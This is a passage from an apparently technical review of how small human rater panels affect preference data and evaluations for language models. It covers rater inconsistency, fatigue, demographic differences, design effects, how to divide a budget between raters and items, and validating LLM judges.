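inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

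Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the other raters. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking their majority label, using a score of 50 to divide harmful from harmless.

The appendix gives a lower figure for the filter than the published 18.6 per cent. When Ghafouri and colleagues drew only from raters with low ratios, the label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), compared with drawing from everyone. When they drew only from raters with high ratios, it changed for 11 (7.3 per cent). The published figure seems to add the two together, although only the 17 changes come from removing inconsistent raters.

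A more basic problem is that a high ratio need not mean inconsistency. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request that ranged from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 and every privacy prompt a 20 has a ratio of 0. One who gives harmless prompts a 20 and dangerous ones a 90, whatever the theme, has a ratio of about 1. The filter keeps the first rater, who looks only at the theme, and removes the second, who reads each request. The supposedly consistent raters may have seemed stricter because they were marking harmless questions about alarming subjects as harmful.

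Removing raters with high ratios therefore changes whose standard the majority represents. Some labels would have flipped anyway, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, on which a panel of five can easily change its majority. A fairer comparison would also show how many labels flip after removing half of the raters at random. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether their filter produces a better reward model. Until someone tests that, a developer has better grounds for excluding a rater who gives different answers to identical items than one whose scores vary within a theme.

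### Fatigue and working conditions

A rater's answers may also depend on working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that strain could push many raters in the same direction, for example towards responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Collecting more ratings tends to average out random slips but not a shared shift like this.

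A small shift in the ratings can cause a large change in the model's behaviour. Suppose raters make 20 per cent of their choices under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. The overall rate of choosing that response then rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, perhaps from 50 to 53 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the comforting response gains a reward advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. If β, the penalty weight for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of that response over the other by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

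Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue only that this could happen. They did not measure any raters, and they call their values for the size of the shift illustrative. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. The most direct test would check whether raters favour reassurance more strongly the longer they work with distressing content, but it would require companies' private records. The pilot study they propose would compare versions of a public model, which could show a difference in emotional style but not its cause.

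Direct measurements are scarce. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other had a kappa of 0.98, and kappa was 0.33 lower when they labelled it more than a day apart. The annotators spread their work over more days in later batches, which the researchers attribute to academic pressure. The result is consistent with fatigue but doesn't establish it, because the researchers did not assign the timing at random and annotators working at the same time might have been talking to each other.

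A developer with a small panel is well placed to investigate unstable answers because it knows who rated what and when. It can repeat items at the start and end of a session, or before and after distressing material, and see whether answers shift in a particular direction. Instability also affects small panels more, since one rater's exhausting month can affect a large share of the data.

### Differences that persist across items

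Disagreement that follows a pattern from one item to the next is not only noise. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, looked for such patterns by having 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed widely. About 60 per cent of their ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". A safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority on 34 per cent of conversations, usually because the expert saw a danger that the majority did not.

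Every rater judged every conversation, so groups could not differ merely because they had seen different material. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis by the DICES team, found that older raters gave fewer "unsafe" ratings. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the combination did, so a developer who compared only men with women would have missed it. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety problems than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more.

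These patterns are hard to explain as random error, but they could still come from different readings of "unsafe". The raters judged each conversation only once, and Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from mistakes and poor task design.

Demographic traits also predict individual raters' judgements poorly. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in harm scores, or 6.9 per cent when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent. This is another reason to pick a varied panel by candidates' answers to shared test items rather than by age or education.

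Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found clear individual patterns among four annotators who had judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or left the matter open, and had explained each answer. Any two annotators agreed only modestly, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.41. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise each annotator from explanations of 250 sentence pairs, then tested it on 250 others. After they reduced the influence of the sentences' content, the classifier identified who had written a single explanation 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4 per cent of the time.

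A language model could learn some of these habits. Chen and colleagues trained a separate version of a small Qwen model on each annotator's answers, which raised its agreement with that annotator's labels from 47 to 64 per cent. They then trained each version to prefer its own annotator's explanations to another annotator's. This made the explanations slightly easier to attribute to the right person but did not improve the labels.

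The models partly learned each annotator's writing style. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used words such as "might" more often. When Chen and colleagues removed the measurable features of style, they could still identify the annotators almost perfectly from groups of explanations, so the annotators differed in more than vocabulary. But the task was about the meaning of sentences, and the annotators differed in things like how they handled missing information, which is closer to reading the question differently than to holding different values. The researchers tested stability across items rather than over time, so it is unknown whether the four annotators would give the same answers, for the same reasons, a year later.

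## Calculating how much a small panel can tell

Two thousand judgements from one rater show in detail what that person prefers, but they show much less about what other people prefer. Collecting more judgements from the same rater averages out lapses of attention, but not lasting differences between that rater and other people. A developer who wants to know what a population prefers can estimate the resulting error from the number of raters and a rough idea of how much people differ.

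### Why more items stop helping

Suppose R raters each score the same N chatbot responses once, and the developer wants to know the average score that the whole population would give to responses like these. Each score is a sum:

score = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + error

The item part is how much better or worse a response is than most. The rater part is leniency. The rater-by-item part is one rater's particular liking for one response, and the error is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same response again. (The earlier ICC formula combined the rater-by-item part and the error as V_rest.)

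If the raters and items are random samples, averaging divides the variance of each part by the number of separate draws behind it. There are N items, R raters, and N × R pairings of a rater with an item, so

variance of the panel's average = V_item/N + V_rater/R + (V_rater-by-item + V_error)/(N × R)

Adding items shrinks every term except V_rater/R. The table shows this effect for ratings on a five-point scale when V_item is 0.3, V_rater is 0.2, V_rater-by-item is 0.3 and V_error is 0.2. The standard error is the typical distance between the panel's average and the population's average.

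| Raters | Items | Ratings | V_rater/R | Other terms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.040 | 0.0040 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.040 | 0.00004 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.0031 | 0.08 |

Having the same five people rate a hundred times as many items barely improves the estimate. Recruiting ten times as many people cuts the error by more than half, with a tenth as many ratings as in the middle row.

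Reward models have a similar limit. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved an upper bound on the gap between a model's average penalty on its training data and its average penalty across the whole population. When R is large, the bound is approximately

√(2g × (V_within/m + V_between)/R)

Here m is the number of ratings per rater, and g is larger when the developer wants more certainty. V_within is how much the penalty varies between comparisons for the same rater, and V_between is how much raters' average penalties differ. As m grows, V_within/m approaches zero, but V_between/R stays the same. For a fixed number of ratings, the bound is lowest when every rating comes from a different rater. The bound is a worst case, so the actual gap may be much smaller. It also assumes that the developer draws raters at random from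 the people the model will serve.

### Leniency cancels in comparisons, but taste doesn't

A developer can avoid the problem of leniency by asking raters to choose between two responses instead of scoring each one. A lenient rater who would add a point to every score would add it to both responses, so the difference between them stays the same.

Taste, the weight a rater gives to particular features, does not cancel. Suppose one extra unit of caution adds w to a response's reward for the average person in the population, and w + u_j for rater j. If response A is more cautious than B by d units and otherwise identical, the difference in reward for rater j is

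(w + u_j) × d

With endless comparisons, the developer could learn each rater's weight exactly. The panel's average weight would then be w plus the average of its members' u_j, and that average is an error if the developer wants w. Its typical size is the standard deviation of u divided by √R. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is 0.25 for four raters, 0.10 for 25 and 0.05 for 100. (Fitting one Bradley–Terry formula to everyone's pooled choices also pulls the weight slightly towards zero, by about 4 per cent in this example when d is 1.)

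An error of 0.25 can reverse a preference. If people on average mildly like caution, with w at 0.2, the average preference in a random panel of four raters will be against it 21 per cent of the time. Optimisation then magnifies the error, as in the example of raters under strain. With β again at 0.1, an error of 0.25 multiplies the odds of the more cautious response by exp(0.25/0.1), or about 12, while an error of 0.05 multiplies them by about 1.6.

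Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, measured both leniency and taste in one panel. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers scored every result from 1 to 5. The raters differed widely in leniency, with average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. They also differed in their taste for length, as each extra emoji raised the score by 0.33 points for one rater and 0.09 for another, and made no clear difference for the third.

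All three raters scored all eight models, so a rater's overall leniency could not affect the ranking, but their preferences among the models could. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when the researchers left out one rater and last when they left out another.

Sadab and Sakhawat conclude that the panel as a whole rewarded length by 0.159 points per emoji, with a standard error of 0.015. Their calculation seems to have allowed raters to differ in leniency but not in how much they favoured length. The three raters' individual estimates average 0.13, with a standard error of 0.10, so another three raters might not favour longer answers at all.

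*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares scores with pairwise choices in aesthetic judgement. When annotators scored items singly, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Their rankings matched the group's somewhat better when they chose between pairs of items, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 instead of 0.71 to 0.87. An annotator's general leniency doesn't affect their ranking, so the improvement probably came from making finer distinctions.

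Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a much larger benefit from comparing answers instead of scoring them when the raters were AI models. On questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, the reliability of a single AI judge's scores could reach at most 0.60, or 0.80 among current judges only, no matter how many questions it marked. When judges chose between two systems' answers, the limit rose to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

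AI judges may have more similar tastes than people do. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much people can differ even when they only choose between two stories. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written each one. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the other from a model without that training. GPT-5 was paired with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 was used at two levels of reasoning effort.

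One student preferred the reasoning model's story 80 per cent of the time and another only 37 per cent. They sometimes had opposite reactions to the same text, with one calling it "very nonsensical" and the other "very cute". The students also compared the stories on five qualities, and the researchers checked which of these best predicted each student's overall choice. Two students relied more on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to nearly all five. With 60 choices per student, these profiles are only rough, but they suggest differences in taste rather than carelessness.

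### How many independent ratings the data are worth

Statisticians describe the effect of repeated ratings from the same people with an intraclass correlation, ρ, in which the common source is the rater. It is the share of variance in the answers to some question that comes from differences between raters. For example, the question might be how often people choose the more cautious response. If each of R raters makes m ratings, all on different items, then

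design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = R × m / design effect

With one rating per item, the earlier variance formula gives the variance of the average as V_rater/R plus all the other variance divided by R × m. Replacing V_rater with ρ times the total variance gives the design effect. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that ignoring this factor can cause enormous mistakes when each cluster is large, even if ρ is small. Here, a cluster is one rater's set of ratings.

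Suppose ρ is 0.05 and a developer has 10,000 ratings. If five raters made 2,000 each, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.05, or about 101, and the data are equivalent to about 99 independent ratings. If 500 raters made 20 each, the design effect is 1.95 and the data are equivalent to about 5,100 independent ratings.

The effective sample size can't exceed R/ρ, however many ratings each person makes. For five raters this limit is 100 when ρ is 0.05, so the five raters here have nearly reached it. The table gives the effective sample size of 10,000 ratings for other values of ρ.

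| ρ | 5 raters | 50 raters | 500 raters | Ceiling for 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,334 | 8,340 | 9,814 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 476 | 3,344 | 8,403 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 913 | 5,128 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 478 | 3,448 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 245 | 2,083 | 25 |

For a single rater, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula that works backwards from the effective sample size a developer wants, n₀, to the number of ratings required:

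ratings required = n₀ × (1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ × ρ)

When ρ is 0.05, 19 ratings from one person give as much information as 10 independent ratings, and 361 give as much as 19. However many ratings one person makes, they give less information than 20 independent ones.

These figures assume that everyone contributes equally. When they don't, the effective number of raters is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of their shares of the data. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors gave about half the data, so the panel was equivalent to at most 18 equal contributors. If 20 people really made 80 per cent of Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons, that panel was equivalent to at most 31. With ρ at 0.05, the whole dataset would carry about as much information as 620 independent ratings.

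When the effective sample size is 99, the other 9,901 ratings still help the model learn a great deal about the five raters, and about anything on which people hardly differ, such as whether a robot has landed upright. The loss of information applies to questions that divide people, and each question has its own ρ. For example, if responses appear in random order, ρ may be near zero for how often raters choose the left-hand response but high for how often they choose the longer one.

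There is little evidence about ρ in preference data. For the story comparisons, the researchers estimated how much annotators varied in their tendency to prefer the reasoning model, separately for each of the three match-ups and six questions. Converted from the log-odds scale, their estimates imply a ρ between about 0.01 and 0.22, and the median variances imply about 0.10. If ρ is 0.10, five raters can't provide more information than 50 independent ratings would, however many ratings they give. But the estimates come from seven students at one university, which is a weak basis for a general figure. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt in data from Arena, a public site for comparing models, but it didn't measure the correlation between votes by the same person.

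A developer can estimate ρ from its own data only if it records who made each rating. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of methods, including most practical ones, cannot recover how much people differ if the comparisons aren't linked to raters. Pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person are enough, so the developer can use an anonymous code for each rater.

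Asking an AI model to rate each item several times is a poor way to enlarge the sample. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Ratings of the same item were correlated because a model that misjudged an item once tended to misjudge it again.

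### Which views a few people miss

Even if every rater's opinion is clear, five people may not reflect the population. Suppose 20 per cent of the population hold some view. Each randomly chosen rater has an 80 per cent chance of not holding it, so the chance that none of the five holds it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

A small panel can also get the majority preference wrong. If 60 per cent of the population prefers response A and 40 per cent prefers B, at least three of five random raters will prefer B 32 per cent of the time. That is the sum of the chances that none (1 per cent), one (8 per cent) or two (23 per cent) of them prefer A.

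| Random raters | Chance of missing a view held by 20% | Chance of missing a view held by 5% | Chance that the majority contradicts a 60–40 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 32% |
| 15 | 4% | 46% | 21% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 28% | 15% |
| 101 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |

It therefore takes far fewer people to find out that a view exists than to measure how common it is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the observed share of raters who hold a view as p(1 − p) divided by the number of independently drawn raters, where p is the true share. When p is 0.6, the typical error is 22 percentage points for five raters and 5 points for 101.

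Including someone who holds a minority view doesn't guarantee that the view has influence in proportion to how common it is. For a view held by 20 per cent of people, 26 per cent of random panels of five will include two or more members who hold it. Those members will supply at least 40 per cent of the ratings if everyone gives the same number of ratings. In 6 per cent of panels, they will be the majority.

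A single taste can affect a panel's ratings of thousands of items. A panel that happens to like caution too much will favour it in medical, legal and financial answers alike, and further items of the same kind will only repeat the mistake. If people's views on different subjects were unrelated, the panel would at least be wrong on some subjects and right on others.

### When the raters are not a random sample

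Few developers draw raters at random from a population. They hire from a vendor's pool, test applicants and keep those who stay. The formulas above then describe how the panel might differ from other people the developer could have hired in the same way, while the pool itself may differ from the population:

average squared error = (pool average − population average)² + V_rater/R

Adding raters reduces only the last term. Suppose 60 per cent of the population prefers A to B, but only 45 per cent of the vendor's pool does. A majority of a five-person panel drawn from that pool will prefer B 59 per cent of the time. With 101 raters, the majority will prefer B 84 per cent of the time, so the larger panel is more likely to give the wrong answer.

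If a developer keeps only applicants who agree with its researchers, its raters will differ less than the population does, and the calculated error will be too small. The story researchers chose the seven most promising of 70 applicants, all from two departments of one university, so their results apply at best to similar readers.

Choosing raters deliberately can work better than choosing them at random when the developer already knows which differences matter. If it knows that a fifth of users hold a certain view, it can make sure that one of its five raters holds it, which removes the 33 per cent risk that a random panel would miss the view. The developer can't then use the panel to estimate how common the view is, because it set the proportion itself.

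Raters who share a workplace may also share biases. If their deviations from the population average have a correlation of c, R raters provide as much information as R/(1 + (R − 1) × c) independent ones. With c at 0.2, five raters are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and adding more raters from that workplace can never raise the equivalent above five. The shared strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect could create such a correlation. Anand measured a similar effect among AI judges, which disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them after adjusting for how they used the scale.

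### Drawing conclusions from a handful of raters

A developer who wants to generalise to other people should base the margin of error on the number of raters, not the number of ratings. Suppose five raters each judge 2,000 pairs of responses and choose the more cautious one 48, 55, 60, 66 and 71 per cent of the time, an average of 60 per cent.

If the developer treats the data as 10,000 independent choices, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points and the 95 per cent interval is 59.0 to 61.0 per cent, so the preference for caution seems certain.

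If the developer treats each rater's percentage as one observation, the standard deviation of the five figures is 9.0 points and the standard error is 9.0/√5, or 4.0. Five figures provide only four (R − 1) degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information about how much raters vary. To allow for this, the developer multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from 48.8 to 71.2, so the population may have no preference for caution. The multiplier is 4.30 for three raters, 2.45 for seven and 2.05 for 30.

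In this example, leaving out one rater at a time gives averages of 63.0, 61.3, 60.0, 58.5 and 57.3 per cent. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting such figures because they show whether one cluster has an unusual influence. Their spread also gives the standard error, which is again 4.0 points.

A result can depend heavily on one person even if removing them changes it by only a few points. In the story comparisons, the reasoning models had an overall win rate of 55.2 per cent. Removing any one annotator shifted this by at most 4.1 points, and the researchers concluded that no individual drove the results. But without the student who favoured the reasoning models 80 per cent of the time, the win rate falls to 51.1 per cent, and most of the apparent preference disappears.

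To resample raters, the developer draws five from its panel at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average, then does this thousands of times. Each draw must include all of a rater's judgements, because resampling individual ratings would treat them as independent. With only five raters, this method gives an interval that is too narrow. In the example, the interval is roughly 53 to 67 per cent, which wrongly suggests a clear preference. For regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues usually recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, a different version that tends to be more reliable.

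**Crossed random effects.** When several raters judge the same items, ratings are related in two ways, because they share a rater or share an item. The researchers in the story study handled both with this model:

log-odds of preferring the reasoning model = overall preference + pair effect + annotator effect

The pair effect allows for one story being clearly better, which would move all seven votes on that pair together. The annotator effect allows for one annotator generally favouring the reasoning model, which would move all 20 of that annotator's votes in a match-up. "Crossed" means that every annotator judged every pair. Annotators varied more than pairs did in 12 of the 18 combinations of match-up and question.

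| Method | Differences it allows for | Intervals that exclude 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling pairs | Between pairs | 10 of 18 |
| Resampling annotators | Between annotators | 5 of 18 |
| Crossed random effects | Between both | 5 of 18 |

Half of the apparently clear preferences therefore looked clear only because differences between annotators were ignored. In 62.9 per cent of comparisons, annotators preferred GPT-5's stories, written with high reasoning effort, to GPT-4o's. The preference stayed above 50 per cent in all 10,000 resamples of the pairs, but the interval that also allowed for differences between annotators ran from 45.7 to 80.8 per cent. None of the three match-ups produced a clear overall preference.

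The five intervals that excluded 50 per cent all favoured the reasoning model. Three concerned emotion or empathy in GPT-5's stories, one concerned emotion in DeepSeek-R1's, and one concerned engagement in GPT-5's. If there had been no real preferences, about one of the 18 intervals would have excluded 50 per cent by chance, so five is more than expected. But the same seven people answered all the questions, so the results are less independent than they look. The engagement interval started at 50.1 and could easily have included 50 per cent if the researchers had adjusted the intervals for having so few annotators.

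The researchers also calculated that the 140 votes in one match-up were enough to reliably detect a preference only if it was at least 13 points away from 50 per cent. This threshold accounts only for differences between pairs. Including differences between annotators, using the study's median variances, raises it to about 26 points. With seven annotators, a real preference of 63 per cent could therefore have little chance of being detected.

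The choice of method mattered even more in Sadab and Sakhawat's study. When they averaged the three raters' scores and compared models across sentences, as researchers usually do, 19 of the 28 differences between models were statistically significant. When they treated each rater as one observation, none were. They estimated the ranking's reliability at 0.34, meaning that about a third of the variance in the models' average scores reflected real differences between models. By their figures, using 27 raters would raise the reliability to the usual target of 0.8, but adding any number of sentences would raise it only to about 0.35.

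Even 27 raters may be too few. Their disagreement about the models could account for all the differences in the average scores, so a larger panel might find no real differences to rank.

Ignoring differences between individual raters can also lead a developer to wrong conclusions about groups. If a few older raters happen to be strict, their many ratings can make age look important. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed about 13,000 ratings by 262 people of how offensive Reddit comments were. Unlike the researchers who collected the data, they found no direct effect of any personal characteristic, and they suggest this may be because they allowed for each rater's leniency. They did find that tastes differed with age, since older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words.

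A developer can plan for these problems with a small pilot in which everyone rates the same items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes how to simulate a larger study from such data, with separate terms for each rater's leniency and for how strongly each rater prefers one model. A pilot with three raters estimates both only roughly, so it is safer to run the simulation with several plausible values.

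### When the panel is the target

These corrections apply only if the raters represent other people. If a model serves one person, it should learn that person's taste, so u_j is no longer an error and the developer can drop V_rater/R from the variance. Rating more items then keeps improving the estimate. The same is true if a company adopts the joint judgement of five named experts as its standard. All 10,000 of their ratings count, and the narrow interval from 59.0 to 61.0 is correct. Likewise, the 19 significant differences between emoji models fairly describe what those three speakers preferred.

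When raters are chosen at random from a small, known group, the developer can reduce V_rater/R according to the share of the group that takes part. If ten of an internal tool's 40 users rate its answers, the developer can multiply the term by 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. If all 40 take part, the term becomes zero.

Other errors remain even then. The items may not resemble what users will ask, and an expert may judge differently next month. If the company replaces one of its five experts, or tells customers that the model reflects the views of the whole profession, the experts are again a sample of a larger group, and the company needs the interval from 48.8 to 71.2.

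## Dividing a fixed budget among raters and items

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could buy one rating on each of 1,000 items, ten on each of 100, or 100 on each of ten. The developer also has to decide how many raters to use, since 1,000 single ratings could come from five people or from 1,000. Some researchers recommend more than ten ratings per item, while others have proved that one is best.

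### Studies that favour many ratings per item

Most of the evidence for collecting many ratings per item comes from a team at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google. In each study, the researchers simulated answers from two models. Model A's answers followed the same distribution as people's, and model B's had some added error. They then varied N and K to find when a statistical test could detect that A was better.

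*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) used data in which people had sorted items into categories, such as toxic and not toxic. Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the team tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on the most favourable metric, but a developer who chooses another metric may need many more. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

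Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied numerical scores and found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many metrics. Extra ratings per item helped most when the metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the raters' average score, while extra items helped most when the metric counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters. Measuring errors more precisely makes little difference to that count. For example, if model A's error on an item changes from 0.10 to 0.11 while model B's stays at 0.12, A is still closer.

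With 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total, to get a significant difference in mean absolute error between two models. More similar models require more ratings, so these numbers are not a general rule.

Both studies treat ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one item, but in a small panel each person rates many. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. One simulation drew raters separately for each comment, and another kept the same raters throughout a batch. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result when 30 per cent of model B's answers were random.

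| Metric | Fresh raters for each comment | Same raters throughout a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (matching the raters' most common answer) | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
| Items won | 500 ratings, 4 per item | 2,500 ratings, 4 per item |
| Mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

The fivefold rise for accuracy is approximate because the researchers tested only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The real increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. The second simulation also allowed repeats when drawing the 20 comments in each batch, which leaves about 13 different comments on average. Some of the rise may come from this reduced variety.

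The DICES conversations provide a cleaner comparison because every rater judged all of them. When 20 per cent of model B's answers were random, finding a significant difference in accuracy took 25,000 ratings if the simulation did not track which rater gave each rating. When it did, 50,000 ratings were not enough.

Korn and Welty advise buying more items when the goal is to match the majority vote. The later study by Pandita and colleagues supports this only for the toxicity data. For accuracy on DICES, the best design had 40 ratings per item. The toxicity data have only five ratings per comment, so a simulation that draws 40 mostly repeats the same answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for toxicity. The apparent advantage of single ratings may therefore come partly from the data having so few raters.

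### The case for one rating per item

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers that answer yes or no. They define the correct answer as the one that a majority of the whole rater population would give. The proof assumes that each label comes from a randomly chosen rater and is more likely to be right than wrong.

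Suppose each label is right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of three is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If the better classifier has an accuracy advantage of ε, its expected lead per item is

(2 × label accuracy − 1) × ε

This is 0.40ε with single labels and 0.57ε with majorities of three, so aggregation makes each item about 1.4 times as informative about the lead. But the same budget covers only a third as many items, which increases the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Using 1,000 labels for majorities of three is therefore only about as good as using 670 single labels.

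The proof applies to sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller test sets and accuracies, and found no meaningful exception. They note that the result may fail if label errors are more common on the items that the better classifier gets right, or if the items themselves are expensive to collect. The result applies to identifying the better classifier, not to estimating how accurate each one is.

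Some empirical evidence agrees with the theorem. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

### Why the answers differ

The two groups of researchers estimate different things. Dorner and Hardt need only the sign of an average over many items, so errors on individual items can cancel out. Mean absolute error depends on how close a model comes to people's opinion of each item, and one rating gives very little information about that opinion. The simulated models also answered each item K times, so a larger K made the models' answers steadier as well as the raters', whereas Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer.

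Suppose people accept 60 per cent of a chatbot's responses on average, and the share who accept a particular response varies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If a different person gives every rating, 1,000 ratings produce these typical errors:

| Design | Error in the average acceptance rate | Error in the rate for one response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 1.5 points | 39 points |
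| 100 items, 10 ratings each | 3.2 points | 12 points |
| 10 items, 100 ratings each | 9.6 points | 3.9 points |

The first design is the best choice for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is generally more acceptable, but finding out whether a particular reply about abortion divides people requires something closer to the third.

If a panel of only five people supplies all 1,000 ratings, differences in their leniency or taste add an error under either choice. This error depends on R, as in the earlier variance formula. Dorner and Hardt avoid it by drawing a new rater for every label. Five raters also can't give one item ten independent ratings.

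### What carries over to training

All of these studies used ratings to compare finished models. None of them trained a reward model, so their results don't support 1,000 ratings or ten per item as a target for training data.

A reward model can learn from single ratings because it generalises across similar items. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the shorter of two answers to a certain kind of question. If 1,000 such questions each receive one rating, about 700 ratings will favour the shorter answer, and training will push the predicted probability towards 70 per cent. Ten ratings on each of 100 questions would contain the same split but expose the model to fewer questions. The developer still needs several ratings on some items to find out whether people are split on each question or mostly agree on each one.

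Most preference datasets already have one rating per item. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four ratings per comparison and randomly kept one of them to imitate typical data collection for RLHF. Dorner and Hardt also cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, who found that with realistic amounts of error, single labels on more items were better for fine-tuning language models. A 2008 study of decision trees found that several labels on fewer items were better when the labels were very noisy.

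The warning about shared raters does carry over, so the developer should decide on the number of people separately from the number of items.

### Building a model judge from a panel

When a panel can't rate enough items, a developer can have a language model imitate the panel's ratings. This model judge can score responses during evaluation or label pairs for training a reward model.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain recommends relying on one expert, who marks each response as a pass or a fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until no new kinds of failure appear. The developer puts some of the critiques into the LLM judge's prompt, compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's, and revises the prompt until they agree often enough.

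At Honeycomb, a company whose product turned plain-language questions into database queries, the judge and the expert agreed more than 90 per cent of the time after three rounds. About half of the examples were failures, so this agreement was far above chance. When data are unbalanced, raw agreement can mislead, so Husain advises measuring precision (the share of the judge's reported failures that are real) and recall (the share of real failures that the judge finds). The developer should calculate both on examples that nobody used to write the prompt.

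Reading the judge's critiques also made Honeycomb's expert realise that he had been inconsistent about some unusual cases. This can improve the expert's standard, but some of the agreement between expert and judge may then come from the expert moving towards the judge. Lin and colleagues found that experts' reasoning did not always help, and the same may be true of critiques, so it is worth testing the judge with and without them.

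### Testing whether the judge can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The developer leaves out one rater and checks, on each item, whether that rater or the LLM judge agrees better with the remaining raters, then repeats this for every other rater.

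Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than Ana on 20, Ana does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The judge's net advantage is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.9, so there is no clear evidence that it is better. But the test adds an allowance because the judge is cheaper. An allowance of 10 points raises the difference to 15 points, or 2.5 standard errors, so the judge beats Ana. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple comparisons.

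Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so current ones may do better. A pass means that the model is an acceptable substitute for a member of this panel. If all the raters overvalue caution, a model that shares their preference will pass easily.

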